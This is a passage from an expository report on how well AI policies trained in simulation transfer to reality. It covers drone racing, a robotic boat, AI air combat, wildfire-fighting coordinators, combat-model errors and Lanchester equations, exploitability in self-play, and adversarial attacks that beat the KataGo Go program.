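The reward function rewarded progress towards the next gate, keeping that gate in the camera's view, and smooth commands, while a crash subtracted 5 points and ended the run. Training ran 100 simulated drones in parallel for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

The team then flew the policy on the real track for three runs, totalling about 50 seconds, while motion-capture cameras recorded the drone's exact position. Comparing that record with the drone's own estimates showed how its perception failed at high speed. These errors varied from run to run, so the team modelled them with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that can generate many plausible errors instead of one fixed value. The errors in predicted acceleration were mostly repeatable, so the corrected simulator estimated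 each correction from the five most similar moments in the recording. Swift trained for another 20 million steps with both corrections. A second round of real flights and retraining brought almost no further improvement.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift's method with three others, including domain randomization. All four completed the track in an idealized simulator, but only Swift's method could finish a lap with more realistic aerodynamics or perception errors. The comparison was unequal because only Swift's method used real data. The others improved when the team gave them the same model of perception errors, but Swift's was still the only method that completed the track reliably. These comparisons all took place in simulation, so they are weaker evidence than the races. Aljalbout and colleagues count champion-level drone racing among the successes of domain randomization,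 but Swift's training did not randomize the drone's dynamics.

Swift won 15 of its 25 races:

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift lost ten races, four after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. Its 15 wins in 25 races could also have come from evenly matched racers, since a standard 95% interval around the 60% win rate runs from about 39% to 79%. The lap times are better evidence of skill. Swift set the fastest race time by half a second and was more consistent than the humans over hundreds of laps.

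Some of Swift's advantage came from hardware. It took 40 milliseconds to react, against an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. The human pilots had a faster camera and could carry on after a crash if the drone still flew, which Swift hadn't been trained to do. Swift also flew for the fastest expected time regardless of its opponent's position, so it may have taken too much risk when leading and too little when trailing.

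### Racing on someone else's track, 2025 and 2026

TU Delft pointed out that the Swift team had controlled the hardware, the track and the conditions. TU Delft's own drone won under stricter terms in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025, where the organisers built the drones and the track, banned motion capture and allowed only one forward-facing camera plus motion sensors. The drone beat three human world champions in successive knockout races and reached speeds of up to 100 km/h, according to *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026). The gap between AI teams was wide, and one team that won podium places in several events had a top speed of 43.2 km/h in the main time trial, according to its members' paper, *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025).

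The Delft drone's fastest time over two laps was 16.56 seconds, while the fastest human time in the published knockout results was 19.14 seconds. But none of its three human opponents recorded a finishing time against it, and neither drone recorded one in the final. The recorded times are better evidence of its speed advantage than three wins in such short races.

Bahnam and colleagues relied on domain randomization, training most of their policies with physical parameters that varied by 40 or 50% around the measured values. For the fastest policy, they narrowed several of these ranges, including the one for maximum motor speed. The drone completed that policy's fastest lap even though the measured forces sometimes fell outside a 30% band around the simulator's values.

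They also used real flights to correct the drone's perception. The camera sat on a flexible mount, and its angle changed whenever the drone hit something or needed a repair. The team then flew a cautious policy round the track, compared where the gates appeared in the images with where they should have appeared, and calculated the new camera angle from the difference.

To test how well simulation predicted the races, the team also ran each policy 100 times in randomized simulations and compared the results with real flights. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were less accurate. Errors in the drone's visual estimate of its position caused some of the real crashes, and the simulator did not model these errors properly. A commander would need to know a policy's failure rate as well as its speed.

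The human side won the next championship, held on 21 and 22 January 2026 according to Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*. Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* (2026) reports that TII Racing flew the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, and the Delft team came second at 12.832. TII's drone then lost a best-of-nine final to the South Korean pilot MinChan Kim. At 4–4, the drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover.

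Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher at the institute behind the losing team, said that unfamiliar lighting can affect a drone's camera and that turbulence from a nearby drone can disturb its sensors until it loses control. The team had trained with disturbances, but she said some problems only become apparent after a real race. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, two hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course and one finished. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports both events. The institute published it on its own website and had little reason to exaggerate its drones' failures.

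*AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack* (Bunker and Bunker, 2026) calls the 2025 result an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" with implications for future war, referring to the program that beat a leading Go champion in 2016. The comparison is reasonable for flying skill, but a Go player responds to every move, whereas a racing pilot mostly flies his own laps. An enemy would try to stop an autonomous drone, and other drones have caused trouble for the autonomous racers even without trying to.

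### A missing detail on a small boat

Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, measured how much one simulator error can degrade a controller's real-world performance. They trained a controller in one simulator to steer a 1.35-metre catamaran over floating bottles and catch them between its hulls. They tested it in a second simulator with independently written physics, then repeated the tests on the water. The boat attempted 15 targets under each of 14 conditions, such as a weakened thruster or an off-centre load, both in simulation and on the water, for 210 matching pairs of runs. A program supplied the target positions, so differences in what the camera saw could not affect the comparison.

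A microcontroller on the boat limits how quickly the thrust command can change, and going from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. The controllers trained with this limit passed within 15 centimetres of the target in all 180 simulated runs and in 179 of 180 field runs. A controller trained without it succeeded in 14 of 15 simulated runs but only 11 of 15 on the water. It swung from side to side and used about twice as much energy. When the team also delayed the boat's position estimate by a tenth of a second, the field result fell to 9 of 15, although the same delay did not harm a properly trained controller. These success rates are imprecise because each is based on 15 runs, but the swinging was obvious in simulation and on the water.

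The second simulator revealed much of this weakness only because the team had measured the signals sent to the real boat's motors, found the limit, and built it into that simulator. If both simulators had left out the limit, their results would probably have matched and been wrong.

Batista and colleagues recommend making a simulator most accurate where the policy is most sensitive, randomizing less important factors mildly, and testing parts separately in repeated field trials. In their case, the thrusters mattered far more than the camera, and even 50-pixel errors in locating the target caused no failures. They caution that other machines may be sensitive to different factors.

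The complete system did less well than the controller alone. In simulation it reached 100 of 100 targets. On the water, using its real camera, it caught 35 of 40 bottles, and a person had to steer it to the other five after the wind pushed them out of the search area. The weak part was a simple rule for choosing the next target, which did not keep track of bottles once they left the camera's view. The team recommends improving the planning before the steering. An operational concept also consists mostly of choosing and ordering tasks, so steering or flying that transfers well is limited evidence that a concept will transfer.

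### From simulated dogfights to real fighters

AI air combat has also moved from simulators to real aircraft, but with far fewer trials. In August 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA held its AlphaDogfight Trials, where a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position and movement, which real sensors can't provide.

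DARPA and the US Air Force then put AI agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. That total does not separate corrections to the AI's flying from changes to safety or interfaces. In September 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. It did not announce who won. The flights show that AI agents can manoeuvre a real fighter against a human opponent, but not that the 5–0 result from simulation holds in real aircraft.

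In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the software company Helsing flew an AI agent called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter. The three flights simulated combat beyond visual range, the last against another real Gripen. A pilot remained on board, and the agent signalled when to fire. In December 2025 Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile in Australia. The shot showed that the aircraft, its data links and its missile work together, but a target drone does not test tactics the way an enemy would.

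Researchers study this kind of combat in simulators that leave out much of what an enemy could do. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents an open simulator that has flight models of several fighters and runs one-against-one engagements about 104 times faster than real time. Sun and Tan state that its radar and missile data are simplified. Its treatment of electronic warfare, communications, weather, countermeasures and terrain that hides aircraft is incomplete. By default, the simulator also chooses the target and the weapon, so a policy learns when to fire but not what to fire at. Sun and Tan describe it as a research tool, not an operational combat model.

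One of their experiments shows how much the success of a tactical policy can depend on the low-level flight controller. They trained a policy only on a simulated F-16 against a fixed scripted opponent, then used it in four other simulated aircraft without retraining. A separate controller turned the policy's decisions about heading, height and speed into movements of the control surfaces. When this controller suited the aircraft, the policy won 45.5% of its fights on average, but when the controller used the F-16's settings, it won 13.2%. In the F-22, this mismatch cut the win rate from 80% to zero. The experiment involved no real aircraft, and only summary results survive.

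### What made transfer possible

The machines that transferred well had stable physics. Swift's propellers behaved the same way in practice and on race day, so its 50 seconds of data were still valid when the races began. If something changed, such as the angle of the Delft drone's camera, the team could measure it again in one flight. A military campaign has some of this stability, because missiles and trucks obey the same physics in peace and war, and a force can measure them in advance. But a campaign also depends on how tired soldiers behave, how well staffs improvise and what the enemy learns, all of which can change from one month to the next.

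The robots' performance was also easy to score. A drone passes through a gate or misses it, and its time can be measured. A campaign is harder to score because it can take ground with ruinous losses, or lose a battle and still achieve its political aim. A staff can assign weights to these results, as IFPV does for target destruction and losses, but it cannot learn from real fighting whether it chose the right weights. A commander also may not know how many enemy soldiers or missiles are left, whereas the Zurich team knew its drone's exact position from motion capture.

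The largest difference is in the number of real trials that are easy to run. Swift's record covers 483 laps flown within a week, and Batista and colleagues made 210 controlled field runs. The X-62A needed 21 flights to reach its first dogfights, and each flight required a trained crew and a safety case. There are no repeatable real trials of a complete campaign.

This limits which remedies a campaign planner can use. System identification, learned corrections and co-training all need recordings of the real system doing roughly what the policy will make it do. Records of past wars can fill some of this gap, but those wars involved different forces and plans. The planner can still use domain randomization, setting the ranges partly from those records and partly by judgment.

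A force can still test many parts of a concept the way engineers test robots. In the island example, the defenders could test their launchers and missiles this way, but they would have to estimate how many days an invader could keep fighting while losing ships, rationing fuel and repairing captured ports.

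## Terrain, friction and accumulated error in campaign models

A drone race simulator has to model one or two machines accurately for less than a minute, whereas a campaign simulator has to model weeks of events, most of which depend on earlier ones. If a convoy arrives late, a battery has no shells the next morning, the infantry attack without artillery support, and the wounded need trucks that the supply staff had planned to use elsewhere. Adding units makes the campaign harder to model because any two units can help, delay or misunderstand each other. Ten units form 45 pairs, and 1,000 units form nearly half a million.

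Terrain determines how fast trucks move, how far a gunner can see and how many routes lead to the front. Atkinson, Kress and MacKay point out that it may also let a force deploy only a fraction of its units at once, whereas the classic equations of combat assume that every unit fights from the start. In a narrow pass, a column of 100 tanks may be able to fight with only its first three. Weather also changes the ground, so a movement speed that was correct in a dry August may be wrong after a week of rain.

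People are harder still to model. Engineers can measure a motor's torque on a test bench, but they can't use one to predict whether a company that hasn't slept for two nights will attack on time, misread its orders or run away.

### Friction

In *On War*, the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the build-up of small difficulties, and thought it was what distinguished real war from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he wrote. He gave the example of a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of a journey before night, but finds no fresh horses, then hills, bad roads and darkness, and is glad to reach the next station. In war, rain can turn a battalion's three-hour march into an eight-hour one, and fog can keep a report from reaching the general.

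Clausewitz stressed that an army's friction, unlike a machine's, isn't concentrated at a few points, because any soldier can cause a delay. So a modeller can't represent it simply by slowing every unit by a fifth, because three battalions slowed equally still arrive together. If each instead has an 80% chance of arriving on time, independently of the others, a plan that needs all three on time will fail about 49% of the time.

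*Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 2004) restates Clausewitz's idea of friction in modern terms and traces it to three basic sources. People have physical and mental limits under the stress of combat. Information is scattered across places, organisations and individual minds, so nobody has all of it when a decision is due. War is also nonlinear, meaning that differences too small to notice can have large effects later. Watts concludes that better sensors and computers may shift friction from one side to the other but can't eliminate it.

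His main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, which he had helped study for an official US survey of the air campaign. Low cloud over Baghdad caused more than half of the planned F-117 stealth strikes to fail or turn back on the second and third nights. Some F-111F crews abandoned their missions because they couldn't find their refuelling tankers. After three days, commanders began moving aircraft to higher altitudes to avoid Iraqi guns and missiles. Pilots dropping unguided bombs from well above 10,000 feet then had trouble hitting bridges and dug-in tanks. A simulator with perfect accuracy data for low-level bombing would therefore have modelled a tactic that the coalition largely stopped using in the first week.

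Friction was much worse on the Iraqi side. In late January, Saddam Hussein ordered attacks, assuming that his ground forces could move at night. A US radar aircraft detected at least two brigades on the roads of eastern Kuwait, and coalition aircraft stopped them before they reached the Saudi border. A model that gave both armies the same friction would not have reproduced this difference.

Watts also judged that the coalition had about as much friction in 1991 as the Germans had when they overran France in 1940. This claim is weaker because friction has no unit of measurement. He proposed comparing how quickly each side makes decisions and how many workable options it has left, but he conceded that these measures cover only part of the concept. Some critics think the concept is too broad to be a precise tool. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, Gardner (2024) concludes,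 much as Watts did, that new sensors, networks, autonomy and computing appear to reduce some kinds of friction, but they amplify others and may add new ones.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a plan requires 20 tasks to go right in succession, and the simulator gives each a 98% chance. The plan then has a 67% chance of working. If the true chance for each task is 95%, the plan's chance is only 36%. Overestimating each task's chance by three percentage points therefore overestimates the plan's chance by 31 points.

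A general limit applies to any fixed concept in a simulator that advances step by step:

|P_sim(win) − P_real(win)| ≤ 1 − (1 − d)ᵀ ≤ T × d

P_sim(win) and P_real(win) are the chances of winning in the simulator and in reality from the same starting situation. T is the number of steps. d is the largest error, in any situation, in the probability the simulator assigns to any set of possible next states.

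If the two campaigns run side by side, their outcomes at each step can be matched so that both take the same turn with a probability of at least 1 − d. They are therefore still identical after T steps with a probability of at least (1 − d)ᵀ, and they can have different winners only if they have diverged.

If d is 0.001 and T is 500, which is about three weeks of one-hour steps, T × d is 0.5 and the tighter expression in the middle is 0.39. A concept that wins 80% of its simulated wars might then win only about 41% of real ones, even though no probability for a single step in the simulator is wrong by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

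This is a worst case, because it requires every error to favour the same side and every separation between the two campaigns to change the winner. Real errors partly cancel out. If 500 independent errors each shifted the result by 0.001 and were equally likely to help either side, they would typically add up to about 0.02. Commanders also correct problems, for example by sending a second convoy when the first is late. But some errors consistently favour one side, such as when a model gives the attacker too much fuel on every day of the campaign.

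For this limit alone to guarantee a result within five percentage points over 500 steps, every probability would have to be correct to within 0.0001. Measuring a probability near 50% that precisely takes about 25 million observations. Using fewer, longer steps does not avoid the problem, because a model that advances a day at a time has to predict a whole day of fighting in each step, which usually makes its error per step larger.

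### When a larger force loses

The limit above doesn't say how errors behave inside a particular model. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, studied a very simple one at the research organisation RAND and found that giving a side more troops could make it lose. The model contains no chance. Its rules, as Watts reproduces them, are short:

| | Blue | Red |
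|---|---|---|
| Losses per step | 1 for every 2,048 Red soldiers | 1 for every 512 Blue soldiers |
| Calls for reinforcements | When Red has at least 4 times Blue's numbers, or Blue is below 80% of its starting strength | When Red has at most 2.5 times Blue's numbers, or Red is below 80% of its starting strength |
| Withdraws | When Red has at least 10 times Blue's numbers, or Blue is below 70% of its starting strength | When Red has at most 1.5 times Blue's numbers, or Red is below 70% of its starting strength |

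Each side can call up to five blocks of 300 soldiers, and a block takes 70 steps to arrive.

When Blue starts with 830 soldiers, the model gives sensible results. Blue wins against up to 2,696 Red soldiers and loses to any larger force tested. When Blue starts with 500, Red can win with as few as 884 soldiers and lose with as many as 1,623, and the winner changes many times between those two sizes.

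The cause is the timing of reinforcements. Suppose Blue has 500 soldiers. If Red has 1,240, its advantage is 2.48 to 1, so it calls for reinforcements at once. If Red has 1,260, its advantage is 2.52 to 1 and it doesn't call. Under these rules, its advantage then grows for a while, and it first calls for reinforcements about 240 steps later, after Blue's have arrived. The 20 extra soldiers have therefore delayed a block of 300 reinforcements, which can decide the battle because either side may be a few steps from withdrawing when a block arrives.

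Dewar and his colleagues showed mathematically that a simplified version of the model with unlimited reinforcements is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start can grow until they change the result. The reversals generally disappeared when they scheduled reinforcements in advance instead of letting them depend on the state of the battle. They also found that larger and more complex models can have the same problem.

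"Non-Monotonicity, Chaos, and Combat Models" warns against assuming that the mathematical chaos in its model is connected to the chaos of real battles. Watts went further and treated the result as support for his view that war is inherently unpredictable. The model suggests this but can't establish it, because real commanders do not wait for a force ratio to cross 2.5 before sending reinforcements. They may send them early because they expect trouble.

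Critics made a similar point about the model during the 1990s. When they replaced its fixed thresholds with decision rules tied to each side's mission, the reversals largely disappeared. Others ran about ten million battles with different settings and drew 144 maps, each showing who won for different combinations of one Red and one Blue setting. Reversals appeared in 78 of the maps. Adding small random variations to the settings smoothed most of the reversals into a zone where either side might win. The problem is not limited to toy models. Analysts working on a US defence review in 1997 found that their large combat model sometimes gave worse results when they added capability.

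Adding randomness doesn't automatically fix a combat model. *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* (Lucas, 1997) showed that the results can depend substantially on where modellers put the randomness and how much they add.

These reversals weaken the common defence that combat models can rank options correctly even if their absolute predictions are wrong. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), a journal version of the RAND work, points out that models can do this only if adding combat power never produces a worse outcome.

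An AI search makes the problem worse because it looks for isolated successes. If it tried every Red force in the example, it could return 884 soldiers as the smallest winning force, although some larger forces lose. Repeating the same battle would not help, because a model without chance gives the same result every time. A staff can guard against this by also scoring slightly different versions of each concept and rejecting concepts that win only with exact numbers. It would have to do something like this anyway, because no commander knows the enemy's exact strength.

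### Testing combat equations against real battles

Most large combat models need a rule for how many soldiers or tanks each side loses. Many use equations that go back to the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who published them in 1916. A general form for Blue's losses is

dB/dt = −a × Rᵖ × B^q

B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers still fighting, dB/dt is the rate at which Blue's number changes, and a measures how effective Red's fire is. Red's losses follow the same form with the letters exchanged. The exponents p and q determine which law applies:

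- In the square law, p is 1 and q is 0. Every Red soldier can find a target, so Blue's losses depend only on the number of Red soldiers shooting.
- In the linear law, both are 1. Red fires into an area without aiming at individuals, so its fire hits more people when more Blue soldiers are there.
- In the logarithmic law, p is 0 and q is 1. Blue's losses depend on its own numbers, and extra Red soldiers don't increase them.

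The choice between the square and linear laws can change which concept looks best. Suppose that 100 soldiers face 100 equally good enemies. If they fight all 100 at once, both sides are wiped out under either law. If they fight two separate groups of 50, one after the other, about 71 soldiers survive under the square law and none under the linear law. A search in a simulator built on the square law would therefore tend to select concepts that divide the enemy and concentrate friendly forces, which would help much less under the linear law.

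According to Stymfal (2022), the square law became the default for large modern battles after a 1954 test against data from Iwo Jima, and few people have since tried to fit other equations to that battle. Later tests against Second World War data have been less favourable. There are few such tests because, as Bracken (1995) points out in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, records of both sides' strength and losses over time are very rare. Bracken used a new database of the German offensive in the Ardennes and the Allied response, covering 15 December 1944 to 16 January 1945. He combined tanks, armoured personnel carriers, artillery and soldiers into one weighted measure of strength for each side and fitted four versions of the Lanchester equations.

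*Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) extended this work to the entire campaign and added air sorties. The form that fitted the data was close to the logarithmic law, not the linear or square law. This suggests that, within the range of the data, adding troops did little to raise the enemy's losses.

In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) compared data on the Ardennes with detailed daily data on Kursk, the 1943 battle between German and Soviet forces. None of the basic Lanchester laws fitted either battle well, and none was consistently better than the others. The equations explained only about 30% of the variation in losses in the Ardennes data.

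One difficulty in fitting campaign models to past battles is deciding which forces to count. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, found that the fit improved considerably when he counted only the forces engaged on each day and left out those nearby. With this restriction, the linear law explained about 62% of the variation, the logarithmic law 54% and the square law, the usual default, 29%. A planner can't easily use this improvement, because before a battle nobody knows which units will be engaged on which day.

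Researchers have also tried giving different weapons their own terms. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019) attributes tank losses to enemy tanks and artillery separately, rather than to tanks alone. This is more realistic, but it requires estimating more unknowns from the same battle.

*Lanchester Equations*, a series of posts by the Dupuy Institute, which built the Kursk database, bluntly concludes that the equations failed the tests on the two campaigns. That is a fair judgment of the basic laws, but it does not settle whether full campaign models fail too. According to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, those models apply the equations to local fights, with values that depend on terrain, preparation and tactics. A model that fits daily losses poorly could also still get a campaign's total right, because overestimates on some days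 can offset underestimates on others.

But the tests were also easier than planning for a war, because the researchers chose the values of a to match losses that had already happened. A planner has to choose them beforehand, for weapons and armies that may never have fought each other. The local values in a campaign model make this harder, because there are more of them and hardly any campaigns to fit them to.

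In early 1991, two US defence analysts named this weakness the "base of sand" problem, a term still in use. They thought detailed models rested on too little real knowledge of how combat works. They had separately concluded that the Defense Department's approach to building and using combat models and wargames was so flawed that only structural changes in management and concept could correct it. The later Ardennes and Kursk tests gave the criticism some support. More computing power has since made the models faster, but it can't supply missing records of how armies fight.

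### The wrong practice fire

A concept that works well in its simulator may fail when the location changes. *Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026) tested this with a fleet of aircraft fighting wildfires. The problem resembles a small campaign because ten aircraft share the work for up to 24 hours, have to return for water and fuel, and face a fire that spreads according to wind, vegetation and slope.

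The team used reinforcement learning to train a coordinator, a program that assigns each aircraft one of 17 tactics every ten minutes. A tactic might be to protect urban areas by attacking the fastest-spreading part of the fire nearby. Each aircraft then chooses its own target within its tactic. The score is

score = 1 − ¼ × (burnt area + cost + emissions + casualties) − escape

Each of the four kinds of damage is measured as a share of the most that could occur in that region, and escape is 1 if the fire leaves the region and 0 if it doesn't. Scores near 1 are therefore good, and negative scores mean the fire escaped.

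One coordinator trained on a model of Palisades, a coastal town in California that burned in January 2025. Another trained on a hypothetical fire in the Pyrenees, and a third trained on both. Each trained on 150,000 simulated fires in total. The team tested them on 1,000 fires in each place and on 1,000 more on the Greek island of Salamis, where none had trained. For comparison, it also ran a fixed rule that assigned the seaplanes to protect towns and the smaller electric aircraft to protect water sources, and a program that chose tactics at random.

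| Average score | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The coordinator trained on Palisades contained 98.1% of the fires there but only 6.2% in the Pyrenees, where random tactics contained 5.5%. On Salamis, it scored lower on average than random tactics. Çetinkaya and his colleagues suggest that Palisades was too easy to teach it much. Random tactics already contained 87.9% of the fires there, so a better choice rarely changed the result. The coordinator trained in the harder Pyrenees kept most of its advantage elsewhere.

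Training on both places removed the weakness without lowering the score in either. Most of this benefit seems to have come from including the hard fires, since the coordinator trained only on the Pyrenees scored almost as well in both places. Most fires in the Pyrenees still escaped, however, since that coordinator contained only 15.5% of them and the one trained on both places had almost the same score.

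How the team combined the fires also mattered. A coordinator trained on Palisades for half the training budget and then on the Pyrenees for the other half did worse in each place than the one trained only there. It may have partly forgotten the first set of fires while learning the second.

Some of the smaller differences are uncertain. The gap on Palisades between the two coordinators trained on a single place is not statistically significant according to the paper's text, but it is according to the table. The team also reports only one training run for each main coordinator, and its statistical tests cover variation between fires, not between training runs. Neither problem casts much doubt on the collapse of the Palisades coordinator, because the collapse is so large.

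A coordinator can also overfit to a single fire within one place. The team retrained the Pyrenees coordinator on fires that always began at the same point. It scored 0.927 on that fire, but −0.069 when the starting point varied within an area of four square kilometres. This makes an earlier result from the same group less impressive. *Leveraging High-Fidelity Digital Models and Reinforcement Learning for Mission Engineering* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026) reported that a coordinator for two tanker aircraft beat its baseline on a single Palisades scenario, which also had a fixed ignition point. Varying the starting points is a form of domain randomization, which helps only with conditions that the designers think to vary. Hotter, drier and windier weather, which was not part of the training, cut the scores of all three main coordinators on Palisades from at least 0.943 to no more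 than 0.380.

All of these tests used the same simulation rules for fire and flight, so good scores in all three places can't reveal an error in those rules. The coordinator also had perfect, immediate information, and every aircraft followed its orders. No engine failed, no airport closed and no message arrived late. Unlike an enemy, a fire also can't learn the fleet's habits.

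## Opponents who adapt and deceive

Unlike physical conditions, an enemy tries to defeat a plan. In the island example, mud and engine failures would trouble both sides whatever they had planned, but an invader who learned that the defenders meant to sink his supply ships could load two extra weeks of fuel into the first wave. The defenders' concept might then fail even if every missile flew exactly as simulated.

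A concept's score therefore applies only to the simulated enemy it was tested against, which is why the best plan changed with the opponent in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

### Exploitability

Exploitability is how much a strategy loses against the opponent best suited to beat it. For a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, the formula is

E(π) = v − min_σ u(π, σ)

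Here u(π, σ) is the average payoff of strategy π when the opponent uses strategy σ, and min_σ means that the opponent picks the σ that makes this payoff smallest. The value of the game, v, is the highest average payoff that a side can guarantee whatever the opponent does. If a strategy's exploitability is zero, no opponent can push its average payoff below v.

Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0 if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Suppose past games suggest that an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Always playing paper then wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for an average of +0.25. An opponent who notices will switch to scissors and win every round. Playing each sign at random a third of the time earns an average of 0 against any opponent.

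| Strategy | Against the modelled opponent | Against the best counter | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper two thirds of the time, the others a sixth each | +0.125 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even mix | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search that scores strategies only against the modelled opponent will return "always paper", the most exploitable strategy in the table. If the opponent adapts with probability q, the average payoff of "always paper" is 0.25 × (1 − q) − q, which is positive only when q is below 20%. The even mix, however, gains nothing from an opponent who really is predictable. A staff facing a rigid enemy might reasonably accept some exploitability, but it would be assuming that the enemy will stay rigid even while losing.

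### Self-play and its guarantee

In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. In the simplest form, the program always learns the best reply to its latest version, which can lead it to cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, it would move from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper. Fictitious play avoids this by learning the best reply to the average of all earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors, that average approaches an even mix of the three moves.

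Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealized forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

Other methods train against a population of opponents. In one, policy-space response oracles, the program plays every strategy in a pool against every other and calculates an equilibrium mixture. It then trains a new strategy to beat that mixture and adds it to the pool. If no possible strategy beats the mixture, the mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game. In practice, though, the program finds the best reply only approximately, so it may miss a strategy that would beat the mixture. Wang and colleagues think that population methods may be more robust than ordinary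 self-play, though they need more computation.

War also doesn't meet the conditions for the guarantee, because both sides can lose and other countries can join. In games with these features, playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee its expected payoff if the other players don't play their equilibrium strategies.

Even in a two-player zero-sum war, the guarantee would cover only the moves in the simulator. Some people play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth sign, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. Against an opponent who always plays the well, an even mix of the original three signs loses two rounds for each one it wins, on average, instead of breaking even. In the same way, if a simulator lets fuel reach the invader only by ship, self-play could produce a defence that no simulated invader can beat, but a real invader could beat it by laying a pipeline. A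 human opponent might think of the pipeline, much as the Red commander in Millennium Challenge 2002 used moves the other side had not expected.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

A computer can reproduce Go exactly, so a Go program trains with no reality gap, and any weakness in its play comes from how it learned. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, learned mainly by self-play and is far better than any human. Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

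The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and get the output, but could not see the network's internal values. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. The attacker began by playing random moves against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it started to win.

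The first attack exploited the rules for ending a game by tricking KataGo into passing too early, when the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The team then prevented KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Training against the patched program produced a different attack. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training this attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's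 estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often did not fall until one move before KataGo lost the ring.

Human amateurs could beat the attacker at Go, but its method also worked for a human player. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games and repeated the attack without help from a computer. On a public server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection to the team. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

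An enemy in war usually can't practise against an exact copy of the other side's plan, and a commander can change the plan once it starts to fail. KataGo was a fixed program, so it was an easier target than a military force in both respects. But Pelrine needed only game records, not access to KataGo's network. The attacker trained on KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, a superhuman program it had never played. An enemy with a similar planning system could therefore look for weaknesses in advance.

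### Repairs that held only against old attacks

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to protect a Go program. The first, already part of KataGo's official training, was to start some practice games from positions containing the dangerous rings. For the second, the team alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the third, it built a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original kind was the cause of the weakness.

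The team then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | Attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | New kind of ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
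| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

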